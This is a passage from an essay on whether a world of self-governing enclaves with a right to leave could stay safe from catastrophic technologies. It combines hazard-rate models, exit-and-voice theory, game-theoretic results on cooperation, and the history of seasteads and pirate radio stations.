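Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people can end it. To estimate roughly how many might have the skill, he counted the scientists who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, which gives a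 median survival time of 3.8 years. If the work were so expensive that only 2,755 entities could attempt it, the median would be 251 years.

These figures show how much depends on the number of people able to end civilisation, but they are not forecasts. The one-in-a-million chance is an assumption, and writing five papers does not give anyone that ability. Sotos accepts that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. His model also assumes that the hazard stays constant and that every attack succeeds.

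The formula also implies that a single enclave with a hazard rate of one in a million adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the century's risk, so an authority could reasonably decide to leave it alone. It could not do the same for all 10,000, or for one enclave much more dangerous than the average. A hazard rate of one in a thousand would by itself give a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe over the century.

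### Who would choose to leave

One reason why an enclave might be more dangerous than average is that its members are not a random sample. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of ten billion, one in a million is 10,000 people. Suppose that 0.1 percent of ordinary people use their exit right and 10 percent of these would-be destroyers do. About ten million ordinary people leave, along with 1,000 destroyers. One leaver in 10,000 is then a destroyer, so destroyers are about 100 times as common among leavers as in the population. In general, when destroyers are rare,

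share among leavers ≈ share in the population × (destroyers' rate of leaving ÷ ordinary people's rate of leaving)

If the leavers settle at random in cities of 5,000, each city has about a 39 percent chance of containing at least one destroyer. A group of 5,000 people drawn at random from the whole world would have a 0.5 percent chance.

This result depends on how often would-be destroyers leave relative to ordinary people, and both rates are invented. Some groups that withdrew from society did prepare attacks, which shows that the danger is real but not how common it is. Other would-be destroyers might prefer to stay in large cities, close to suppliers, universities and targets. If would-be destroyers as a whole left less often than ordinary people, exit would make the enclaves safer than the world around them.

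The ratio would also depend on how strictly the authority policed everyone else. Bostrom points out that, without global coordination, people with bad intentions can already look for countries with looser controls on dangerous biological materials. If the authority watched every laboratory except those in one enclave, that enclave would become the obvious destination for such people. If 90 percent of destroyers left instead of 10 percent, they would be about 900 times as common among leavers as in the population.

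Even so, selection doesn't justify watching only the people who leave. With the original figures, an authority that investigated every leaver and nobody else would miss the 9,000 destroyers who stayed. It would also investigate 9,999 innocent people for each destroyer it found.

The danger also depends on how destroyers distribute themselves. The 1,000 who left could scatter over hundreds of cities, mostly alone, or form about 33 groups of thirty. Grouping makes far fewer cities dangerous, but a group can divide up work that one person couldn't do alone. If the weapon takes a team of five, the scattered destroyers may achieve nothing, while each of the 33 groups has enough people. If one person is enough, scattering is worse because the authority has many more places to search.

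### When communities fail together

The formula treats communities as independent, which they would not be. If all 10,000 relied on the same AI system to refuse requests for weapons, one flaw could expose them all in the same year. In the extreme case, either every community causes a catastrophe in a given year or none does. If each community's hazard rate is still one in a million, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the century then falls from 63 percent to 0.01 percent, but the catastrophes would all come at once and nobody would be left to help. If catastrophes never coincided, the chance of at least one could be as high as *p* × *N* × *T*, which here is 100 percent.

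Communities may also copy each other. Bostrom expects that after one city-destroying attack, people everywhere would think of such an attack as something they could do. That would make a second catastrophe more likely, but it would change the chance of the first only if failed attempts also attracted imitators.

Not knowing the true hazard rate has a similar effect to dependence, because any error applies to every community. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of a catastrophe over the century falls from 63 percent to 43 percent. Sotos argues that variation around a given average always lowers a civilisation's chance of survival. That is true if the hazard rate differs between communities, but not if people are uncertain about a rate that all communities share.

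A century without a catastrophe would then raise the chance that *p* is zero from 50 to 88 percent and lower the risk for the next century to about 10 percent. This assumes that technology stays the same. A new technique could make that record almost irrelevant.

### Why catastrophe need not be inevitable

If the hazard never changes, the chance of catastrophe approaches 100 percent as the years pass, however small *p* is. It is tempting to conclude that a world with many unmonitored communities must eventually destroy itself. But the hazard can fall. If *H*(*t*) is the combined hazard of all communities in year *t*, and it is small in every year, then

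chance of never having a catastrophe ≈ e^(−[*H*(1) + *H*(2) + *H*(3) + …])

If the sum in the brackets grows without limit, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If it approaches a finite total, the risk over all future time stays below one.

In the example, *H* starts at 1 percent a year. If it then falls by 2 percent of its current value every year, the sum approaches 0.5, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 39 percent. Suppose instead that *H* falls more slowly, to half its starting value after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on. The world then has a 50 percent chance of getting through the first century and a 10 percent chance of lasting 900 years. The chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero, even though each year is safer than the one before.

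Each new community adds to the combined hazard. If the number of communities doubled every fifty years, each community's hazard rate would have to fall by more than half over the same period for the combined hazard to fall. An unlimited right to found new communities is therefore harder to make safe than a right to move between existing ones.

There are reasons to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting development is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Further development can produce protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In an earlier version, however, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly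 with the scale of the economy and research soon yields diminishing returns. According to *Summary*, an outline of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks it very unlikely that anything people do today could bring the risk extremely low and keep it there for a very long time.

The economic argument also assumes a planner who can spend the extra wealth on safety. A rich world might pay for secure laboratories everywhere, but an enclave outside the planner's reach could decline to build them. Its neighbours would then have to rely on defences outside the enclave.

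### Whether enough people want destruction

Many people doubt that the "apocalyptic residual", the set of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, is large enough to worry about. Most violent groups have goals such as territory or a change of government, and would gain nothing from a plague that killed their own supporters. The few who want destruction for its own sake may lack the skill or patience to cause it. Very destructive weapons have existed for decades, but no private group has devastated civilisation with them.

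Bostrom replies that the number of destroyers may matter less than people expect, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and a new technology would let some number between one and 10,000 do it, with each tenfold range equally likely. Persuading half of them to give up would save the world only if the technology required more than 5,000 people, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent. Bostrom similarly suggests that halving the residual would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

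This reply is convincing for technologies that almost anyone could use. But if a weapon still requires rare skills, only a small group could make it. Bostrom agrees that screening job applicants at certain laboratories could then reduce the risk substantially for a few years. An AI that guided novices through the work would remove much of that protection.

The good record so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and fine magnesium dust almost everywhere. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would think a planet-wide fire absurd until they had learned a lot of chemistry, by which time one of them could start it. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this planet, but the point does not depend on them. Scientists deliberately look for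 particular effects, so they can find dangers that chance would not have produced in billions of years.

### Defences instead of inspectors

Nielsen also observes that no technology is dangerous in isolation. Fire is less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant materials, building regulations and a fire brigade. A virus that would devastate one world might be a nuisance in another. This suggests that people could protect themselves from an enclave without entering it.

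Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has built a programme around this idea called defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power widely, instead of relying on a central authority to restrain everyone. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Filters and ventilation already clean most indoor air, pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath, and ordinary medical facilities will soon be able to make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 percent of people wear masks when their devices warn them and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months.

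An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If a virus would normally spread from each person to four others, and clean air halves this, each person infects two. If 60 percent of infected people then avoid passing it on, the average falls to 0.8. The outbreak would shrink even if nobody knew who released the virus and the other 40 percent ignored advice on how to avoid spreading it.

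Defences reduce the hazard even if just as many people attack, because

hazard rate = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

If defences stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, the risk over a century in the earlier example would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent. Even an enclave full of destroyers might then do little harm outside its borders. The world would have a defence advantage, meaning that protecting a place takes far fewer resources than attacking it.

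Sotos gives several reasons why defences might lag behind. Attackers can switch methods, and each method may need a different response. Influenza A alone has about 880 million possible variants that differ from the original by two genetic letters, though few would behave differently. People must also detect an attack, then invent a vaccine, test it, make perhaps billions of doses and deliver them before the disease spreads too far. Leaders may decide too late. These problems apply more to vaccines than to clean air, which protects against many airborne diseases and doesn't depend on leaders making a decision during an attack. But filters would do nothing against an attack on crops, and Bostrom warns that for some technologies the attacker may keep the advantage permanently.

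Another objection, which Buterin takes seriously, is that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, before anyone has built the defences. In that case, he would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One version would require industrial AI chips to receive weekly signatures from three international bodies, without which they would all stop working. So even a leading advocate of decentralised defence would, in an emergency, accept a central power to shut down these chips in every enclave, though this would be much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera.

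### The centre's own risks

Buterin's main objection to central control is that the centre is often the source of the danger. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that safety regulations usually exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI. Bostrom acknowledges that a surveillance system could also help a despot crush every rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might lock it in globally by never allowing anyone to try an alternative.

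These dangers should be added to the danger from enclaves. Let *g* be the chance per year that the central authority itself causes a catastrophe, whether through error, capture or deliberate tyranny. Suppose enclaves without oversight have a combined 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and oversight would remove nine-tenths of that risk. The total annual risk with oversight is then 0.1 percent plus *g*. If *g* is 0.2 percent, oversight lowers the risk over a century from 63 to 26 percent. If *g* is 1 percent, oversight raises it to 67 percent, and the world would have been safer without the authority. The risk is the same with or without oversight when *g* is 0.9 percent.

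Nobody can estimate *g* with any confidence, and counting catastrophes leaves out how bad each one would be. A plague that killed 15 percent of humanity would be appalling, but the survivors could rebuild. A permanent tyranny might be worse, while a corrupt authority that people could replace after ten years would be much less bad. Anyone who justifies universal oversight by citing small probabilities of disaster must also count the small probability of permanent tyranny.

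Oversight might also create enemies. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism adds people to the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance gradually became oppressive, it could radicalise more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance. In the example above, oversight that doubled the number of attempts would remove 80 percent of the enclaves' hazard instead of 90. Ćirković illustrates the effect mainly with fiction, so its size is unknown, but it gives the authority a practical reason to treat dissenters well.

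Better design could reduce *g*. Bostrom suggests a system that works only if several independent parties consent, and that shows each official only the information a particular decision requires. Nielsen asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave other freedoms intact. Existing systems rarely have much outside oversight or divide the work among organisations with different motives, which he finds encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. He has not worked out a design, and any guarantee would have to hold even if later officials wanted to remove it.

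Waiting to build a surveillance system until a danger appears would avoid these drawbacks for a time. Bostrom objects that the world might have only hours or days between a discovery and its misuse, too little time to build one. Building the system in advance and leaving it switched off would solve that problem, but whoever later took control of it could switch it on.

### What would make one enclave matter

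An unmonitored enclave on Earth can endanger everyone only if a weapon meets three conditions. A group small enough to live in the enclave must be able to make the weapon from what it already has or can get unnoticed. A single use, or a few, must do damage across much of the world. And other communities must be unable to contain the damage once it begins.

Today's nuclear weapons fail the first condition, a poison gas fails the second, and a virus that clean air could stop fails the third. Confining the equipment to a few places can sometimes make a technology fail the first condition without anyone having to inspect the enclave. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA to everyone, so nobody else would need a machine to make it.

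An engineered pathogen might one day meet all the conditions, and so might an ASI that a small group could build on ordinary hardware. Either could endanger everyone even if nearly all of the 5,000 meant well. Moving the group farther away would help against a pathogen, and Ćirković counts space settlement as a safety measure partly because people could test risky technologies far from everyone else. Distance might not help against an ASI that could travel, or against other dangers that could spread between stars.

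## How a right to leave changes cooperation among those who stay

People who leave a country change it, even if they are harmless. If 5,000 opponents of AI move to a floating city, their old country has 5,000 fewer people who will vote, sue or march against the spread of AI. Politics there may become calmer, or a bad policy may survive because its best critics have left.

The economist Albert O. Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a country can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. One of his starting points was a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which performed badly but provoked little demand for reform. As Lowenstein (2025) retells it, the angriest freight customers had switched to private lorries and no longer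 complained to the railway. Competition might still have forced the railway to improve if the state had not covered its losses.

Hirschman thought of exit and voice mainly as alternatives, so that more of one meant less of the other. East Germany seemed to fit, since many of its critics ended up in West Germany. But in 1989 people fled and demonstrated in large numbers at the same time, and the combination brought down the government. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) concluded that the relationship was more complicated than his model had implied, and credited Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist, with pointing out that exit and voice had worked together.

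*Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism*, an online essay, quotes Hirschman's account of protests in Leipzig. People waiting for permission to emigrate gathered outside a church and chanted "We want out". On 4 September somebody shouted back "I'm staying here", and a week later a crowd was chanting "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that some of them had meant this as a warning that the government would not get rid of them.

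Both patterns may hold. When people leave gradually, the community loses critics one at a time, mostly out of sight, but when many leave at once, everyone sees how many of their neighbours are unhappy. This also makes those who remain think about why they are staying. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, also argues against the usual view that exit suppresses protest. It is less clear that mass departures would have this effect where leaving is an ordinary right, because moving away would not be an act of defiance.

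### Games that people may decline to play

People who stay also have to keep contributing to what they share, and game theorists have studied how the option to leave affects that. The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. In an example from Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and loses 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator loses 4. Anyone who declines to play gets 0.

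The option to decline seems likely to drive out the cooperators. Suppose each player thinks there is a 60 percent chance that their partner will cooperate. A player who plans to cooperate can expect 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 and should stay out, while one who plans to defect can expect 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 1 = 3.2 and should play.

In *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) studied people in the laboratory who could choose whether to enter a game. Those who intended to cooperate entered more readily than those who intended to defect, so cooperators met each other more often. This raised total earnings and improved their position relative to the defectors, although the cooperators were no better than anyone else at recognising defectors.

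A likely explanation is that people expect others to act as they would themselves. With the payoffs above, a cooperator who thinks 80 percent of people would cooperate expects to gain 0.8 by playing, while a defector who thinks only 10 percent would cooperate expects to lose 0.3 and stays out. But this advantage is fragile. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, a later experiment from Orbell's group, subjects rejected potential partners more often when those partners intended to cooperate than when they intended to defect, which surprised the researchers.

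When the same people meet repeatedly, leaving can also serve as a punishment. Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, simulated a program that never defects but leaves as soon as its partner defects. It did well against a variety of rivals, including Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. One possible reason is that leaving limits losses. With the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates loses 40 over ten rounds with someone who always defects, and Tit for Tat loses 13. A player who leaves after the first round loses only 4 and can look for a better partner.

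The defector can look for someone new too. If he finds a new victim every round, he gains 6 each time, so a partner's leaving punishes him only if he runs short of partners or new ones learn how he has behaved. The person who leaves also needs somewhere to go. *Using an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Exit Option to Study Alliance Behavior*, which reports a later tournament, advises giving a partner a second chance after one betrayal, then deciding whether to stay based on how good the next best alternative is. A resident of the floating city whose neighbours cheat her can sail to another town, but a resident of the only settlement on Mars may have to put up with it.

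### Cooperators, free-riders and loners

Most of what a community shares involves more than two people. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including free-riders who paid nothing. In repeated experiments, contributions usually start high and soon fall to almost nothing. The mathematician Christoph Hauert and his colleagues modelled a version in which players can instead be "loners", who stay out and collect a small fixed sum.

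Semmann (2003), in *Human Cooperative Behavior*, reports an experiment that tested this model with real money. In each round, six people chose whether to join the game or take a safe €1.25. Those who joined then chose whether to pay €1.25 into the pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.6. If *S* people join and *c* of them contribute, the payoffs in euros are

free-rider: 1.25 × 3.6 × *c* ÷ *S*

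contributor: the same amount, minus 1.25

loner: 1.25

If all six contribute, each ends up with €3.25. But each contribution of €1.25 returns only €0.75 to the person who made it, so anyone who stops contributing is €0.50 better off. Free-riding spreads until the pool is nearly empty. Free-riders then get almost nothing, so people drop out and become loners, who get a safe €1.25.

Once most people have dropped out, the groups that still form are small, and contributors in small groups get back more than they put in. If only three people join, a contribution of €1.25 returns €1.50 to the person who made it. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* gives the general rule that the dilemma relaxes whenever the group is smaller than the multiplier applied to the pool. Free-riders still do better than contributors within any one group, because they receive the same share without paying. But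 contributors are more often in groups with other contributors, so they can do better on average across groups. Cooperation therefore recovers and more people join, until the groups are large enough for free-riding to be profitable again. Contributing, free-riding and dropping out follow each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski recruited 280 first-year biology students and divided them into twenty groups of 14. Each group played 57 rounds anonymously, with a computer choosing six players each time. For the first seven rounds, the screen showed false results that made six groups seem to be mostly loners, eight mostly contributors and six mostly free-riders. In the eighth round, as the model predicted, students who thought they were among loners most often contributed, those who thought they were among contributors most often became free-riders, and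 those who thought they were among free-riders most often stayed out.

The remaining fifty rounds were genuine. The most common strategy changed in the predicted order significantly more often than in the opposite order. Over the last thirty rounds, players stayed out about 32 percent of the time, contributed 30 percent of the time and free-rode the other 38 percent. Cooperation therefore survived without anyone identifying or punishing the free-riders. No group played without the option to stay out, so the comparison with the usual collapse of cooperation relies on other experiments.

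But cooperation did not make the players much richer. Contributors earned an average of €1.32 and free-riders €1.46, hardly more than the loners' €1.25 and far below the €3.25 each player would have earned if all had contributed. In the model, contributors and free-riders earn the same as loners on average in the long run. The option to leave kept cooperation from collapsing but did not bring it close to full cooperation.

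These results also depend on the assumption that a loner can neither harm nor exploit the people who stay, and lives on a fixed income independent of the pool. The floating city would resemble such a loner if it fed itself, ran its own hospitals and released nothing dangerous. But Semmann points out that nobody can stop sharing the global climate, and the same is true of protection from pandemics or from a hostile ASI. One community's departure also doesn't give the others a larger share of such protection, whereas it would in a game that divides the pool among those who join.

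### When outsiders gain from other people's restraint

Economists have studied this case mainly through environmental treaties, where a country that refuses to cut its pollution still enjoys the cleaner air from other countries' cuts. No third party can enforce these treaties, so each country must find it worthwhile to stay in. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) adapts the standard model and notes that its results apply to international agreements more generally.

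In a simple version of this theory, each community can refrain from something that harms others, such as releasing a pollutant. A community that refrains loses 3.5 and gives every community, including itself, a benefit of 1. No community would refrain alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. But if *k* communities agree to refrain together, each member gets *k* − 3.5, so they all gain if there are at least four of them.

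A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose that the remaining members continue only if it is still worth their while. With 100 communities in the world, a member's choice looks like this:

| Members | Payoff for staying | Payoff for leaving | What the member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three give up | Stays |
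| 5 | 1.5 | 4, because the other four continue | Leaves |
| 20 | 16.5 | 19 | Leaves |
| 100 | 96.5 | 99 | Leaves |

Only the coalition of four is stable. Each of its members knows that the agreement will collapse if it leaves. In any larger coalition the others will continue, so a member who leaves saves 3.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own restraint. An outsider has no reason to join the four either, because its net benefit would fall from 4 to 1.5. The stable coalition has four members whether the world contains ten communities or 10,000, so its share of the total gain from full cooperation falls from 40 percent with ten communities to 4 percent with 100.

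The members of a large coalition might threaten to abandon all restraint if anyone leaves. But if one of 100 left, each of the other 99 would lose a payoff of 95.5 by carrying out the threat, so they would be tempted to forgive. Barrett's second model allows repeated dealings, but only punishments that the parties would not agree to call off when the time came. It led to the same pessimistic conclusion.

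A coalition can grow if membership brings something that outsiders cannot have. A community that leaves a large coalition gains 2.5, which is what it gives up through restraint minus its own share of the benefit. If members receive a private advantage worth more than 2.5, or outsiders suffer a penalty greater than that, every member of a large coalition will stay and every outsider will want to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

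Trade penalties are strongest when most communities already belong to the coalition imposing them. Suppose that each member refuses to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 0.05 from each refusal. Four members can then impose a penalty of only 0.2, which is too small to matter. Once there are 52 members, a community loses more by leaving than it saves, and the remaining 48 will want to join. If each refusal hurts the member as much as the outsider, the coalition needs 76 members to have this effect. Somebody has to bring the founding members together before the incentive can work, and those members must be willing to lose trade in the meantime.

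Such a penalty would probably hurt the floating city, since 5,000 people cannot make all their own medicines and computer chips, but it would not affect a colony that made everything itself. Reserving benefits for members has a different weakness, which is that it works only if the benefits can be withheld safely. If the central authority denied its vaccines to communities that don't pay for worldwide disease monitoring, an epidemic in an unvaccinated city could spread to the communities that do pay.

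Less ambitious agreements may attract more members. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) assumes that signatories cooperate only partly, and finds that the coalition can be large and grow over time. This is encouraging for a world with only four minimum rules. But partial cooperation is more useful for cutting carbon emissions, where every tonne avoided helps, than for controlling weapons that could kill millions.

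A ban on such weapons also creates different incentives. If it protects people only when every community obeys, each community knows that its own defection would end the protection, so most have a strong reason to comply. But a single community that does not value the protection can end it for everyone, and the others then have little reason to keep complying. A central authority able to enforce the rules would remove both problems, but without one the outcome depends on what every community wants.

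### Leaving as a check on rulers

People have hoped for centuries that the freedom to leave would make rulers behave. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, found the idea in Montesquieu, who welcomed the bill of exchange because merchants could use it to move their wealth out of a king's reach. Turgot applied the argument to people in 1778. He expected the asylum offered by the new American republic to oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Supporters of charter cities now hope for similar competition between governments.

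Ireland is an encouraging example. In the late 1950s about 15 of every 1,000 residents emigrated each year, and in 1958 the government adopted a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open how much of this was due to the plan and how much to the weakness of the British economy, where most of the emigrants had gone. East Germany, facing a similar loss, built the Berlin Wall in 1961. An exit right is supposed to prevent a government from responding as East Germany did, so it needs protection most when a government is losing the most people.

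Exit can also hurt governments that govern well. Hirschman observes that the rich often move their money abroad when a country tries to tax them more or to share the gains from growth more evenly. The threat to leave can therefore block a reform that most citizens want, and it gives the most influence to those who can leave most easily.

For the threat of exit to restrain rulers, they also have to need the people who might leave. Turgot's princes needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all the work, policing and defence, a government might not need its citizens. The governments in *AI 2040* pay every citizen a large dividend, so they might even save money when people left. Like the Nigerian railway, such a government might have little reason to improve to keep people from leaving.

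Exit may also make a regime more stable by removing people's motive for revolt. Many socialists, anarchists and other radicals left Europe for America before the First World War. Hirschman cites a study of Italy in the decade before the war that found fewer socialist voters in areas with more emigration. He conjectures that this helped democracy, because governments felt safer extending the vote once many of their angriest subjects had gone. This would plausibly explain why emigration and voting rights grew together.

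The effect may not last. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) examines a reform in late 1983, after which East Germany let an additional 65,200 people leave. Crime fell at first in the places that lost the most people, but several years later more people from those places tried to cross the border illegally. Emigrants gave their friends and relatives contacts in the West, and others learned from their success that defying the authorities was a good way to get a permit. An open exit right would not reward such defiance, but emigrants would still encourage others to follow them.

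However, the people who leave may be the ones a country needs most. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany between 1848 and 1933, examines the more than one million Germans who moved to the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. An increase of one standard deviation in emigration between 1848 and 1854 is associated with a Nazi vote share 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher some eighty years later. Earlier and later waves of emigration, which were mainly economic, show no such association. This fits the idea that Germany lost its liberals, but the difference is modest and much else happened in those eighty years.

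Hirschman had personal reasons to worry that exit harms those who stay. He left Germany as a young man after Hitler came to power, as did most young Jews he knew, and Heins (2020) quotes him as suspecting that guilt about the weakened community they left behind was the true origin of his book. But he also said that by then nobody could have used voice effectively, whether they stayed or not. Keeping reformers at home helps only if the government allows some reform, and if it doesn't, the right to leave may save their lives.

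The case for a right to leave seems stronger when people are leaving a single community than when they are leaving the central authority. A country that treats people badly may lose them to another, and if its reformers leave, that country suffers most of the damage. But the central authority loses nothing when the 5,000 move to the floating city, because its rules still bind them there. It therefore has little reason to improve. People could put pressure on it only if they could get beyond its reach, which would also make their departure dangerous.

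Hirschman's examples of stateless societies suggest what might happen if people could leave easily. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who disliked a chief joined another band, and a band's membership could change beyond recognition within a few months, so chiefs had little power to abuse. But Hirschman concludes that easy exit also helped to prevent any larger government from forming, and that such societies were no match for centralised ones. Easy exit would make it hard for an authority to oppress people, but equally hard for it to stop a weapons programme.

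If nobody can leave the central authority, its subjects need another way to restrain it. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson argues in *Exit and Voice*, an essay with the same title as the German study, that some things, such as a workplace or a power grid, must have a single policy for everyone involved. He says the people affected should decide that policy democratically, because otherwise the owner decides and everyone else can only submit or leave. The minimum rules are an extreme case, since people who dislike them cannot even leave.

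This suggests that the 5,000 should keep a vote on how the central authority is run, wherever they live, so that it still hears from its critics after they leave their old country. But a vote restrains the authority only if somebody can make it accept the result, and neither Nozick nor Alexander explained who would do that.

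## What states have done about seasteads, data havens and charter cities

The floating city has real predecessors. Since the 1960s, people have set up radio stations, a data centre and several self-declared countries at sea, and investors have persuaded one government to let them write most of the laws for a piece of its land. Hardly any of these founders threatened anyone, so we can't learn much from them about whether states would have stopped a secret weapons programme in time. But all of them still needed things from the outside world, and governments could use those needs to put pressure on them.

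### The law of the sea

A state's law applies in its territorial sea, which can extend 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast. Most of the rules for the waters beyond come from the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982). Article 89 bars states from claiming any part of the high seas. The convention gives private groups no right to do so either, although founders of sea colonies have sometimes concluded that they may. Several other articles keep such groups under some state's jurisdiction.

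Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship must sail under the flag of a single state (article 92), which must control what happens on board (article 94). Any country's warship may board a ship without a flag. Article 60 covers fixed structures. Within its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore, a coastal state alone can authorise artificial islands, and its customs, health, safety and immigration laws apply on them. An artificial island has no territorial sea. Economic zones cover more than a third of the ocean, including most of the shallow water where building is easiest.

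Farther out at sea, a floating city of 5,000 people could exist lawfully, but it would probably need a flag state willing to register it. Its residents would still be citizens of some country, so at least two governments could claim jurisdiction over them.

Article 109 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea closed a gap that offshore broadcasters had used. When someone transmits radio or television to the public from the high seas in breach of international regulations, several states may prosecute: the broadcaster's own country, the state where the ship or platform is registered, any state where people can receive the broadcasts, and any state whose licensed stations suffer interference. A station therefore gains very little by choosing a lenient flag. A treaty on engineered pathogens could copy this design and give jurisdiction to every state that an outbreak might reach, without creating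 a new world body. However, offshore stations were broadcasting to northern Europe around 1960, and the convention did not come into force until 1994.

### Pirate radio and its suppliers

Britain acted without waiting for the treaty. Radio Caroline began playing pop music in 1964 from a ship off the Essex coast, outside the three-mile limit that then applied, and other stations followed. They operated outside the BBC's monopoly and without a licence, but nearly all their food, fuel, records, presenters and advertisers came from Britain.

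The Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967 targeted those links by making it a crime to supply the stations from Britain or advertise on them, and for British subjects to work for them. Most stations had closed by the time the Act took effect in mid-August, and the navy never had to board a ship. Six weeks later the BBC launched its own pop station, Radio 1, with several former pirate DJs as presenters, so listeners had less reason to want the old stations back.

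Radio Caroline kept going with supplies from the Netherlands, which had no such law yet. In March 1968 the Dutch firm that serviced its two ships had them towed to Amsterdam over unpaid bills. The station returned in the 1970s and broadcast from the sea, with long gaps, until 1990. One country's embargo was enough to ruin most of these businesses, but a determined crew could survive it as long as another country let its firms sell to them.

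### Three settlements that governments removed

Founders who built permanent structures fared worse. Giorgio Rosa, an Italian engineer, built a 400-square-metre platform in the Adriatic, just outside the waters Italy then claimed, and declared it independent in May 1968 as Rose Island. He had escaped Italian taxes and building permits, but he still relied on boats from Rimini for visitors and supplies. Italian police took over the platform in June, and the navy blew it up in February 1969.

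In January 1972 a group led by Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, proclaimed the Republic of Minerva on two reefs south-west of Tonga, where it had piled up sand to make dry land. The group chose the reefs because no state clearly owned them. Tonga claimed them in June and sent an expedition to raise its flag. Minerva had no soldiers or foreign allies to oppose the claim, and neighbouring governments accepted it in September.

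The most recent removal was in 2019. Chad Elwartowski, an American, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, were living in a small cabin on a floating column off Phuket. They believed it was outside Thai territory, though it was well inside Thailand's economic zone. In April the navy accused them of threatening national sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. They fled before sailors boarded, and the navy towed the cabin away. The company behind it moved to Panama and built floating homes there with the government's permission.

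Force was easy to use in all three cases because almost nobody was there to resist and no other state cared enough to protest. Removing 5,000 people, many of them children, would be far harder to justify and to carry out. None of the three governments had to show that the settlers had harmed anyone. Italy and Thailand treated the claim to be outside their control as the offence. Under the minimum rules, that claim would not be an offence.

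### HavenCo, a data haven with too little law

Sealand is the best-known exception, since it has outlasted every attempt to remove it. It is a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former army officer, had run a pirate radio station on another old fort until a court found that the fort was in British waters. He took the platform in 1967 and, according to Social Media Collective's *Why Data Havens Don't Work* (2012), defended it against rival broadcasters with petrol bombs. He then declared it a principality. In 1968, a British court concluded that it had no jurisdiction over a shooting there because the platform was too far from shore.

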